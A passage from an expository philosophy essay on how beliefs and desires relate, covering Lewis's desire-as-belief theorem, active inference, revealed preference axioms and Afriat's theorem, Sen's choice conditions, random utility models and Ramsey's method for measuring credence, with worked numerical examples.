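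This is a better defence than calling every motive a cold desire, because it gives us some way of checking for the desire besides the action. We can even stretch it to cover the vote for Meane, if the thought of cheating the better candidate makes you uncomfortable. It also explains depression easily, since depression can weaken a desire without changing the belief. But Roberta's distress starts when she watches the film. It shows that she cares about the workers then, but doesn't by itself show that she cared about suffering before.

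### Lewis's theorem

Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. If wanting something is tied to believing that it would be good, how much a rational person wants it should match how strongly she believes this. Write A for some proposition, A° (which Lewis pronounced "A-halo") for the proposition that A would be good, V for how much she wants something to be true, and Cr for her credence. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that for every A, and however her beliefs change,

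V(A) = Cr(A°).

Lewis argued that no one who revises her beliefs in the standard way can keep to this equation.

In the vote example, A is the proposition that the department hires Meane. You missed the meeting, so you don't know whether he got the job. You also don't know whether hiring him would be good, and you give each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. A colleague you trust then says, "Either they've hired Meane or they've missed a good thing", which means A or A°. This rules out only the case in which they rightly turned him down. Under *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for learning, you set your credence in that case to zero and scale the others up in proportion.

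| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, though it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that hiring Meane would be good was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Now it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. To conform to the thesis, you must now want Meane hired to degree 2/3.

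In the decision theory that Lewis used, which Richard Jeffrey developed, the value of A is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each is *given that A is true*. Let a good hire be worth 1 and a bad one 0. Then

V(A) = Cr(A° given A) × 1 + Cr(not-A° given A) × 0 = Cr(A° given A).

Before your colleague spoke, this value was (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2. Afterwards it is (1/3) ÷ (2/3), which is also 1/2. It stays the same because it averages only over the two cases in which Meane is hired, and the remark left both of them possible and equally likely. Your credence that hiring him would be good also counts a case in which he isn't hired, and that case has become more likely.

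Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that approximate versions of the thesis also fail. Suppose you had thought it very unlikely that Meane would be hired, with a credence of 0.01 for each case in which he is and 0.49 for each case in which he isn't. After the same remark, your credence that hiring him would be good is 0.50 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.98, but the value of hiring him is still 0.5.

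Lewis's own proof is more general. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set it out in a few lines. Assume *invariance*, that learning A doesn't change how much you value A. If the thesis holds both before and after you learn A, then Cr(A°) = V(A) before, V(A) is the same after, and your new credence in A° is Cr(A° given A). So

Cr(A° given A) = Cr(A°),

and whether A is true must be irrelevant to whether A would be good. You might start out with credences like that, as in the example, but one remark from a colleague can make the two sides unequal. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either conditionalisation or desire as belief, and he gave up desire as belief. Other results followed, among them one by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

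### What the replies give up

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the anti-Humean should have used a conditional credence: V(A) = Cr(A° given A). In the example, both sides equal 1/2 before and after the remark. The change is also reasonable because how much I want something should depend on how good I expect it to be if it happens. Douglas Campbell (2017) reconstructs Lewis's answer in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*. On this reconstruction, Lewis accepted that the equation is consistent, but thought it amounted to saying that there is one objective good by which all rational people measure everything. Two rational people with the same evidence and starting credences would then have to want the same things. Lewis had meant to argue against a more modest view. Campbell objects that the equation has no such consequence, because each person could have a different standard of what counts as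 good. Price's version looks to me like the natural repair, and Lewis never refuted it.

Douglas Campbell also argues that the original thesis survives. If it is true, he says, credence in A° must already be a conditional credence, so it is a mistake to treat A° as one more proposition whose cases we can list beside those of A. He acknowledges that this invites a different objection. In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis argued that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. If Lewis was right, the proposition A° does not exist.

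Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest replacing Jeffrey's measure of value with that of *causal decision theory*, which values A by what would happen if someone made A true, not by how likely things are given the news that A is true. In the example, suppose that hiring Meane has no effect on whether hiring him would be good. The case in which the department missed a good thing now counts in favour of hiring him, because hiring him would have been good. The value of hiring him is then 1/2 before the remark and 2/3 after it, as the thesis requires.

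Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows that this escape does not always work. On some standard versions of causal decision theory, an agent who is certain how outcomes depend causally on her actions weights those outcomes exactly as Jeffrey's theory does, so the contradiction returns. Williams prefers to question whether every proposition is one that a person could learn on its own, without otherwise changing her views about what is good. That doubt is reasonable in general, but the colleague's remark seems an ordinary enough thing to learn.

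Hájek and Pettit drop the assumption that A° stays the same proposition while the agent's beliefs change. On some theories "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", so what would make it true depends on the speaker's state of mind. When your credences shift, the proposition shifts too, perhaps in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, since we can always find some proposition with the right credence. The move might also make disagreement impossible, because if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we can both be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are built alike will take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and so will still have something to argue about.

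Bradley and List keep the equation and invariance by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world by a factual part and an evaluative part, and suppose that the agent's credences in the two are independent, so that learning a fact never changes her view of what is good. In the example, the credences start out independent, since each of the four cases has a credence of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But "A or A°" is partly about facts and partly about values, and the remark makes the credences dependent. Meane's being hired and its being good now each have a credence of 2/3, so independence would require a credence of 4/9 that both are true, but that credence is 1/3. The construction therefore works only for someone who never learns anything that mixes facts and values. Bradley and List accept that the separation can't always be kept up, and say that we should drop invariance where it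 fails.

Orri Stefánsson argues that invariance was false all along. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, explain that on the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, value measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news, and once you are certain of a proposition, its value becomes that of a tautology. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that whether invariance holds depends only on how we choose the scale. It holds if we keep the values of the individual cases fixed, and fails if we move the zero point whenever the agent learns something.

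If we move the zero point, the thesis can still hold after the colleague's remark, but not after every remark. Suppose that missing a good hire is worth 0 and avoiding a bad one is worth 1, so the four cases average 1/2. The remark rules out a case worth 1, and the other three average 1/3. If we add 1/6 to every value to bring the average back to 1/2, the value of hiring Meane becomes 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which equals your credence that hiring him would be good. Suppose instead that the colleague had said, "Either they turned Meane down or hiring him was a mistake." The remaining cases are worth 0, 0 and 1, so we again add 1/6. The value of hiring him is now 1/6, but your credence that it would be good is 1/3. So rejecting invariance blocks Lewis's proof but doesn't make the simple equation true.

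Bradley and Stefánsson give a different reason for rejecting that equation. Your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and just as certain about Bob, so on the thesis saving either has a value close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but no credence can be close to 2. The trouble is that the thesis allows only two grades, good and not good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person wants something to the degree that she expects good from it, which allows as many grades as we like:

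V(A) = 1 × Cr(goodness 1 given A) + 2 × Cr(goodness 2 given A) + …

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. They can still disagree about whether people's desires determine how good an outcome is. So Lewis's theorem is a good objection to one equation but does little to settle whether beliefs can move people. Bradley and Stefánsson note that even Smith allows that rationality may require someone with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

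### Wants as predictions

Neuroscience has supplied another reason to doubt that desires are separate from beliefs. *Predictive-processing* theories describe the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. It can revise the prediction, which is how these theories explain perception, or change the input, which is how they explain action. When you raise your arm, your brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and your reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. The mathematics has terms for predictions and errors, but none for desire.

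*Active inference*, the branch of this work that deals with decisions, writes a preference as a prior probability over observations. The agent gives a high probability to the observations she prefers, and chooses the action that she expects to bring them about. Any set of utilities can be turned into such a prior:

P(o) = e^u(o) ÷ (the sum of e^u over all the outcomes).

The woman deciding whether to cross the street gave the good coffee a utility of 10, the machine coffee 4 and the wasted trip −2. Her prior probabilities are then about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.000006. To score an action, we take the natural logarithm of each outcome's prior probability, multiply it by her credence that the action will lead to that outcome, and add the results. With a credence of 0.8 that the café is open, crossing scores about −2.4 and staying in about −6.0. These are her old expected utilities of 7.6 and 4,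 each lowered by about 10, so she crosses as before. The full theory adds a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty, which might lead her to look out of the window first.

In "Beyond Desire?" (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark defends the predictive account of motivation and argues that it leaves room for what we ordinarily call desires. In "Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain" (2020), however, Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argue that theories in which animals only minimise the mismatch between expectation and reality leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

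Colin Klein had raised a similar worry in "What do predictive coders want?" (2018). If all an animal does is avoid prediction errors, why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there? The usual answer is that animals expect food, warmth and company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. Klein thinks the solutions within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute, and that the more abstract *free energy principle* avoids the problem only because it is a highly idealised model. In 2020, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection, and Sander Van de Cruys, Karl Friston and Clark replied in "Controlled Optimism".

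Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer (2022) offer a way to reconcile the theory with everyday psychology in "Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology". They grant that the models of movement need not include desires, but they identify terms in the models of decision-making that encode what the agent desires and how strongly. They also simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The café example supports their view. The woman's prior probability for good coffee is 0.9975, but her forecast is 0.8 if she crosses and 0 if she stays in. If she learns that the café has closed, her forecast should change but her prior should not. Calling both predictions hides the difference between what she thinks will happen and what she is trying to bring about.

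### What behaviour could decide

When Roberta joins the boycott, a Humean can say that the film showed her how to serve a desire she already had, and Nagel can say that it gave her a belief that produced a new one. The boycott itself doesn't favour either account, but her earlier behaviour might. If she had always paid attention to people in distress, and gone out of her way to help them before she had any view about what she owed them, that would be some evidence that she already had the desire. If she showed no sign of it until someone convinced her that she ought to help, that would support Nagel's account, though a Humean could still say that the desire had been dormant.

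Behaviour can also count against some predictive theories. Suppose the café is shut every time the woman tries it. If her preference for coffee were an ordinary learned prediction, each failure should weaken it, and she should eventually stop looking. If she comes to expect nothing from the café but walks further and further to find another, her preference has stayed the same even though her forecast has changed. A predictive theorist can allow for this by making the preference a prior that failure doesn't revise. No record of where she goes for coffee could then distinguish her from someone with the matching utilities and the same interest in gaining information.

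## When do choices determine a single preference ordering?

Economists have mostly left open what goes on in a shopper's mind. They ask whether some ranking of the things she could have bought would account for what she did buy, and whether only one ranking would.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that used only prices and purchases. The older theory explained purchases by utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. Samuelson aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" by placing conditions on the purchases themselves (quoted in Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

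As Beck explains, Samuelson's condition gave only some of the restrictions that utility theory puts on demand, although Wong, in *New theory*, quotes Samuelson's claim that the result "included all the elements of the previous analysis". Hendrik Houthakker found the remaining restrictions in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, so a programme meant to get rid of utility now provided a method for calculating it. Samuelson may not have minded, since Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about the middle of 1938 he supported a theory that kept utility as a ranking.

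Some economists still hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Beck repeats the common objection that such a preference couldn't explain a choice. If a woman's preference for the café's coffee is just her choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. The axioms that follow test whether a ranking fits the choices, whichever view of preference is right.

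### The three axioms

Suppose that on occasion *t* an agent faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ. Write pₜ·x for what a bundle x would cost at those prices. If x would have cost no more than xₜ, the agent could have had x and took xₜ instead. Economists then say that xₜ is *revealed preferred* to x, and they distinguish a weak and a strict version:

- xₜ R x if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x
- xₜ P x if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·x

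The strict version assumes that the agent always wants more of something. If x cost less than xₜ, the bundle she bought, she could have bought x plus a little more of something she wants. She chose xₜ over that better bundle too, so she must strictly prefer xₜ to x. Without some such assumption, any choices would fit the theory, because an agent who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

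Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define three axioms in these terms:

- The *weak axiom* (WARP) forbids reversals between two bundles. We never find both x₁ R x₂ and x₂ P x₁.
- The *strong axiom* (SARP) forbids cycles of any length among different bundles. We never find x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ R x₁, where each bundle differs from the next.
- The *generalised axiom* (GARP) forbids only those cycles that contain a strict preference. We never find x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ together with xₙ P x₁.

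With two goods, an agent violates all three if she buys the bundle (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and the bundle (4, 2) at prices (2, 1).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, she spent 10 on one bundle when the other cost 8. So (2, 4) P (4, 2) and (4, 2) P (2, 4). No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

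With only two goods, any data that satisfy the weak axiom also satisfy GARP. With three goods this is no longer true, which is why Samuelson's theory needed Houthakker's addition. Suppose a shopper buys one kilo of fruit a week:

| Week | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | pears |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | plums |

Suppose a shopper bought apples one week when pears were cheaper, pears another week when plums were cheaper, and plums in a third week when apples were cheaper. No two purchases contradict each other, because each week the remaining fruit cost more than she spent. But if each purchase shows that she preferred the fruit she bought to the cheaper one, then she preferred apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and no single ranking can include all three preferences.

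The strong axiom and GARP treat ties differently. If both goods cost 1, and the agent buys (1, 3) one week and (3, 1) the next, each bundle is weakly revealed preferred to the other. The strong axiom counts this as a violation, but GARP allows it because she may like the two bundles equally.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function gives every bundle the agent bought at least as much utility as any other bundle she could have afforded at the time.

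An agent who maximises such a function will satisfy GARP, because no numbers can represent a cycle that contains a strict preference. The surprising part is that GARP is enough. To build the function, we look for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase, such that for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

We can think of λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money on occasion *t*. The inequality requires that xₛ be better than the bundle she bought by no more than the value of the extra money it would have cost. Suitable numbers uₜ and λₜ exist whenever GARP holds, and finding them is a routine computing problem. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across the occasions. If x was affordable on occasion *t*, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the utility of x can't exceed uₜ.

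The function we get this way is continuous and *concave*, which means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Neither property requires an extra condition on the purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if any preference for more fits the purchases, a concave utility function does too, so purchases of this kind can never show that an agent's true utility function isn't concave.

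The theorem guarantees that a ranking exists, but not that there is only one. Suppose the agent buys (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle cost her 10, and the other would have cost 14. She satisfies every axiom because she could never afford the bundle she didn't buy. If we set both λs to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by no more than 4. We could give (6, 2) a utility of 3 and (2, 6) a utility of 0, or the reverse, or give both 0, so we can't infer from her purchases which bundle she likes better. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* calls the ordering in such cases underdetermined. To learn which she prefers, we would have to find or arrange an occasion when she can afford both, for example by giving her 8 to spend when both goods cost 1.

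Passing the test therefore means little if the budgets hardly overlap, as may happen when a household grows steadily richer. Each year it can afford what it bought the year before, but it couldn't have afforded this year's purchases last year, so a reversal can't arise.

### Measuring how far purchases are from consistent

When budgets overlap, long records of choices nearly always contain some violation. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2015) notes that nearly everyone who makes 50 such choices is likely to fail an exact test. Measuring how badly they fail is more useful than checking whether they pass.

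Afriat's answer, the *critical cost efficiency index*, treats the agent as if she had spent only a fraction *e* of what she really spent. A purchase xₜ now counts as revealed preferred to x only if

pₜ·x ≤ *e* × pₜ·xₜ.

As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count, and the cycles eventually disappear. The index is the highest value of *e* up to which GARP holds, so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1. In the example with bundles (2, 4) and (4, 2), setting *e* at 0.9 makes each budget of 10 count as 9. The other bundle cost 8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 each budget counts as 8, so neither preference is strict, the contradiction disappears, and the index is 0.8.

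Polisson and Quah (2024) explain what such a number means in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. For any well-behaved utility function we attribute to the agent, there is at least one occasion when she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less. For some such function, she could never have saved materially more than that. If she likes the two bundles equally, for instance, then she spent 10 each time when she could have bought the other bundle for 8. If she likes one of them better, she could have saved even more when she bought the other.

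Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that many empirical papers are mistaken to say that someone with an index of 0.8 "wastes" 20% of her income. Waste makes sense only relative to a goal she could have reached more cheaply, and no single utility function fits her choices. Suppose her goal is just to end up with the same bundles. In the example above, she could have bought the same two bundles for 16 instead of 20 by swapping the occasions, a saving of 20%. But in one of Echenique's examples, the two bundles cost 1 each, and on the other occasion they would have cost 0.8 and 0.5. The index is again 0.8, because removing one link is enough to break a cycle, but swapping the occasions would have saved 0.7 out of 2, or 35%.

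The index also does not measure how often an agent is inconsistent. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, although a single ranking describes most of Alice's choices but only half of Bob's. The index measures the worst contradiction in the record, so it is a poor guide to how well a ranking would predict the next choice.

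### Choosing from a menu

Many choices don't involve prices, such as picking a dish, a candidate or a holiday from a *menu*, the set of options on offer. The economist Amartya Sen showed that two conditions are enough for such choices to determine a preference ordering. C(A) denotes the options the agent would be willing to pick from menu A, which may be more than one if she is indifferent.

- *Contraction*: if she would pick x from a menu, she would also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains x. If x is in C(B), and A is a part of B that includes x, then x is in C(A).
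- *Expansion*: if she would pick either x or y from a menu, then on any larger menu she would pick both or neither. If x and y are both in C(A), and A is a part of B, then x is in C(B) exactly when y is.

Sen compared this to sporting titles. If the world champion comes from Pakistan, she must also be the champion of Pakistan. And if two players share the Pakistani title and one of them is a world champion, so is the other.

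If an agent meets both conditions on every menu formed from a finite set of options, then a complete and transitive ordering accounts for all her choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the same result using a version of the weak axiom for menus, and note that contraction is enough by itself if she always picks exactly one option. Only one ordering fits, because her choice from each pair shows how she ranks that pair. This is the clearest case in which choices determine a single ordering, but it requires much more information than most observers have. We need to see her choice from every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten options, and we need to know every option she would have been willing to pick. If we see only the one she took, we can't tell whether she preferred it or was indifferent.

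An agent can break the contraction condition without being erratic. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses a hotel in two steps. She first crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and costs less, and then chooses among the rest by some more complicated rule. Suppose the list contains a two-star inn at 60, a three-star hotel at 100 and a four-star hotel at 90. She crosses out the three-star hotel and chooses the inn over the four-star hotel. But if the list contains only the inn and the three-star hotel, she crosses out nothing and may choose the three-star hotel. Removing a hotel that she didn't want has changed her choice, so no single ordering fits. Someone who knew that she chose in this way could still work out both steps from her choices.

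### The last apple

Sen's best-known objection to such conditions, in his 1993 article "Internal Consistency of Choice", uses the example of a polite dinner guest. She is offered a basket with one apple in it. She would like the apple but doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore picks an apple from the menu {nothing, this apple, that apple} but picks nothing from {nothing, this apple}. This violates the contraction condition, even though being polite is a perfectly good reason for her choices.

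The usual reply is that we described her options badly. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different acts. She would rather take an apple and leave one for someone else than go without, and she would rather go without than take the last one. Described this way, her choices fit a single ranking.

This reply is surely right about the guest. But if we may redescribe the options whenever two choices conflict, we can remove any conflict. We could build the whole menu into the description of each option, as in "this apple, from a basket of two". No option would then appear on more than one menu, so the contraction condition would never apply, and anyone's choices would count as consistent. Similarly, the agent who bought (2, 4) and later (4, 2) becomes consistent if we treat bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday as different goods.

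Describing options more finely also changes what the ranking represents. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ordering, we need options such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". Thoma points out that ordinary desires, such as wanting to taste coffee or to stay calm, are much coarser. If Thoma is right, the ordering we recover from choices already combines several wants with the woman's beliefs about her circumstances, and it isn't the kind of want that Davidson paired with a belief.

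We therefore need some limit on redescription. John Broome proposes that we distinguish two options only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. Most of us would agree it is reasonable to care about taking the last apple and unreasonable to care whether it is Tuesday. But Broome's proposal gives up Samuelson's ambition, because we need a view about what it is reasonable to care about before we can say whether someone is consistent.

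I think a better safeguard is to require that the new description predict something. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should take it when everyone else has gone home, or when her host brings in another basket. If she still leaves it, politeness was the wrong explanation. We could test an example from Rubinstein and Salant in the same way. Someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer concludes that this person prefers A, when in fact he ignored the contents of the files and just likes to take the one on top. Reversing the pile would show whether he was choosing by position. But the observer would think of reversing it only if he already suspected that position mattered, and the single choice gives him no reason to suspect that.

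### Choices with noise

So far we have counted a single reversal as a contradiction. That is too strict for someone who orders coffee on nine mornings and tea on the tenth for no particular reason. *Random utility models* allow such reversals. In the simplest kind, each option has a fixed value plus random noise that is redrawn on every occasion, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. We then try to explain how often she picks each option, not every individual choice.

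The best-known formula for pairs is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a positive strength v, and says that

P(x over y) = v(x) ÷ (v(x) + v(y)).

If we write each strength as v = e^u, this becomes

P(x over y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))),

so the probability depends only on the difference between two utilities. The formula follows from the random utility model if the noise is independent for each option and has a particular shape, known as the Gumbel distribution.

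Suppose that coffee has a strength of 6, tea 2 and water 1. The agent picks coffee over tea with a probability of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and tea over water with a probability of 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. From these two probabilities, we can predict that she will pick coffee over water with a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

Noise in her choices lets us compare the strengths of her preferences. If she always chose coffee over tea and tea over water, we would know only the order. Because she reverses the first choice less often than the second, we can infer that she prefers coffee to tea more strongly than she prefers tea to water. But we can measure these strengths only relative to the noise. If her preferences were twice as strong and the noise were twice as large, she would choose each drink from each pair just as often.

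*Strong stochastic transitivity* is a test of this whole family of models. It says that if the agent picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then

P(x over z) ≥ the larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z).

In the example, she must pick coffee over water at least 75% of the time. If the true figure were 60%, no model with fixed values and independent, identically distributed noise could be right, whatever the noise's distribution. If it were 95%, her choices would pass this test, but the Bradley–Terry formula would still be wrong, since it predicts 86%. We also need many observations. With 20 choices per pair, the observed share typically differs from a true 75% by about ten percentage points by chance, so 14 coffees out of 20 would be no evidence of a violation.

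An agent can fail the test for good reasons. Someone torn between a concert and a restaurant meal might pick each half the time, but always take the meal with a free drink over the same meal without one. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires her to always choose the meal with the drink over the concert. But a free drink is unlikely to end her hesitation, and she may still choose the concert nearly half the time. The noise is correlated across the two meals, because on a night when she is in the mood for a meal, she is in the mood for it with or without the drink.

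A more general random utility model can handle this. In the version Dziewulski and colleagues describe, the agent draws a whole utility function at random each time and maximises it. This is more realistic, but it makes a single ordering harder to find. Suppose she has three equally likely moods. She ranks coffee above tea above water in the first, tea above water above coffee in the second, and water above coffee above tea in the third. She then picks coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee, each two-thirds of the time. She has a consistent ordering at every moment, but her majority choices form a cycle. Because she has three different rankings of the drinks, no amount of data will give us a single one.

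Allowing for noise doesn't explain the choices of Sen's guest either. In every random utility model, adding an option to a menu cannot make any existing option more likely to be chosen. But the guest never takes the apple when it is the only one, and takes that same apple perhaps half the time when there is another. To explain her choices, we still have to describe the options differently.

### What nobody can offer

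All these methods need a menu that contains the options we want to rank, but some options can't appear on the same menu. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a game that we can think of as two friends trying to meet. Both would most like to meet at the Italian café, would settle for the French one, and would hate to miss each other. If one friend knows that the other is going to the French café, she goes there too, which shows that she would rather meet than not. But none of her choices can show that she would rather meet at the Italian café than at the French one, because she can't choose where her friend goes.

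Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, take this to its limit. Suppose that a person cares about the menu as well as about what she gets from it, and write u(death | {cake, death}) for the utility of dying when she could have had cake. Her preferences might be

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death})

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake}).

Suppose a woman takes cake over a painful death whenever she has a choice, but would like best for someone to impose the death on her without giving her any choice. Nothing she chooses can count against this hypothesis. We can't test it by asking her to choose between a menu with only cake and a menu with only death, because that is also a choice between cake and death, so she will take the cake again.

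Köszegi and Rabin don't believe that anyone is like this, but they point out that we reject the hypothesis because it is absurd, not because of anything the person chose. When we give people what they would have chosen, we assume that they rank the options the same way whether or not they do the choosing. That assumption is safe for cake and death, but less safe for a man who always takes the quiet table at the back of a restaurant and would be offended if the waiter put him there.

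## Why do the same choices fit different beliefs and wants?

At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb and thinks she is dead. She has taken a sleeping potion and will soon wake, so he could leave with her, but he drinks poison. If we inferred his preferences from his choice without considering his false belief, we would wrongly conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

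The American philosopher Daniel Hausman uses Romeo to argue that choices alone don't reveal preferences. His *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) urged economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. His *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011) argues that the preferences economists work with are subjective states, which determine choices only together with beliefs.

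A less dramatic case, from the philosopher Francesco Guala, appears in Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better, but wrongly believes it is closed. If Tony never learns his mistake, he may go to Bella Napoli every week, and his choices will satisfy all the revealed-preference axioms, so tests of consistency won't distinguish him from Vincent.

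Hausman accepts that we can infer preferences from choices once we know the beliefs. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that even then the inference may fail. Berneman imagines an investor who wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will earn more than a mutual fund. She buys the mutual fund anyway, by mistake or because she gives in to an emotion. If we knew her belief and saw her purchase, we would wrongly conclude that she wanted a lower return. But even if people always do what has the highest expected utility for them, their choices can still fit very different beliefs and wants.

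### Two doctors, one treatment

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, which we can give a cost of 1. Leaving an ill patient untreated is a missed case, with a cost of *k*. If the doctor's credence that the patient is ill is *p*, treating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *k*. So the doctor treats if

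*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of illness and counts a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm. Ben thinks the chance is 50% and counts a missed case as 1.5 times as bad.

| | Credence | Cost of a missed case | Treats above | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 1 |
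| Ben | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Anna and Ben both choose to treat. If a new test convinces both that the chance of illness is 30%, Anna will still treat and Ben will stop. If the true rate of illness is 20%, Ben treats because of a factual error that better statistics could correct, while Anna treats because of how much she minds missing a case.

We could tell the doctors apart if we saw them decide about patients whose chance of illness everyone agreed on. Their decisions would show how much each doctor minds a missed case, and we could use that to work out what they believe about other patients. But we would first need to know what probability the doctors assign to some event.

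### Ramsey's bets

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to start measuring beliefs and wants together, from preferences alone. The old way to measure a belief was to offer a bet for money. Ramsey thought this inexact, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, and because some people particularly like or dislike betting.

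His method takes four steps. We can apply them to the woman who is thinking of crossing the street for coffee.

1. **Find a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake.** Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good for the agent. That a coin will land heads is a natural candidate.
2. **Check that her credence in it is 1/2.** Offer her a good coffee if the coin lands heads and a wasted trip if it lands tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she prefers the good coffee to the wasted trip but doesn't mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We don't need to know how much she likes coffee.
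3. **Use the coin to measure her wants.** Suppose she is indifferent between a machine coffee for certain and a coin toss between a good coffee and a wasted trip. Then the machine coffee is exactly halfway between them. If we put the good coffee at 10 and the wasted trip at −2, the machine coffee is worth 4. If she is also indifferent between a cup of tea and a coin toss between the two coffees, the tea is worth 7.
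4. **Use her wants to measure her other beliefs.** Suppose she is indifferent between having the tea and crossing the street, which will get her a good coffee if the café is open and a wasted trip if it isn't. Writing *p* for her credence that it is open, we have *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 7, so *p* is 9/12, or 0.75.

The numbers 10 and −2 are arbitrary. Any other pair gives the same *p*, as long as the good coffee gets the higher number. Ramsey also stated conditions on her preferences under which the method works, and showed that the credences it yields obey the laws of probability.

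Her indifference between the two gambles shows that her credence is 1/2 only if the coin is ethically neutral, meaning that how it lands doesn't affect what the prizes are worth to her. It would not show this if, for example, she would enjoy her coffee more after heads than after tails. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, objects that her choices can't establish that the coin is neutral. We see only that she is indifferent between the gambles, and we have to assume neutrality.

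### What Savage added

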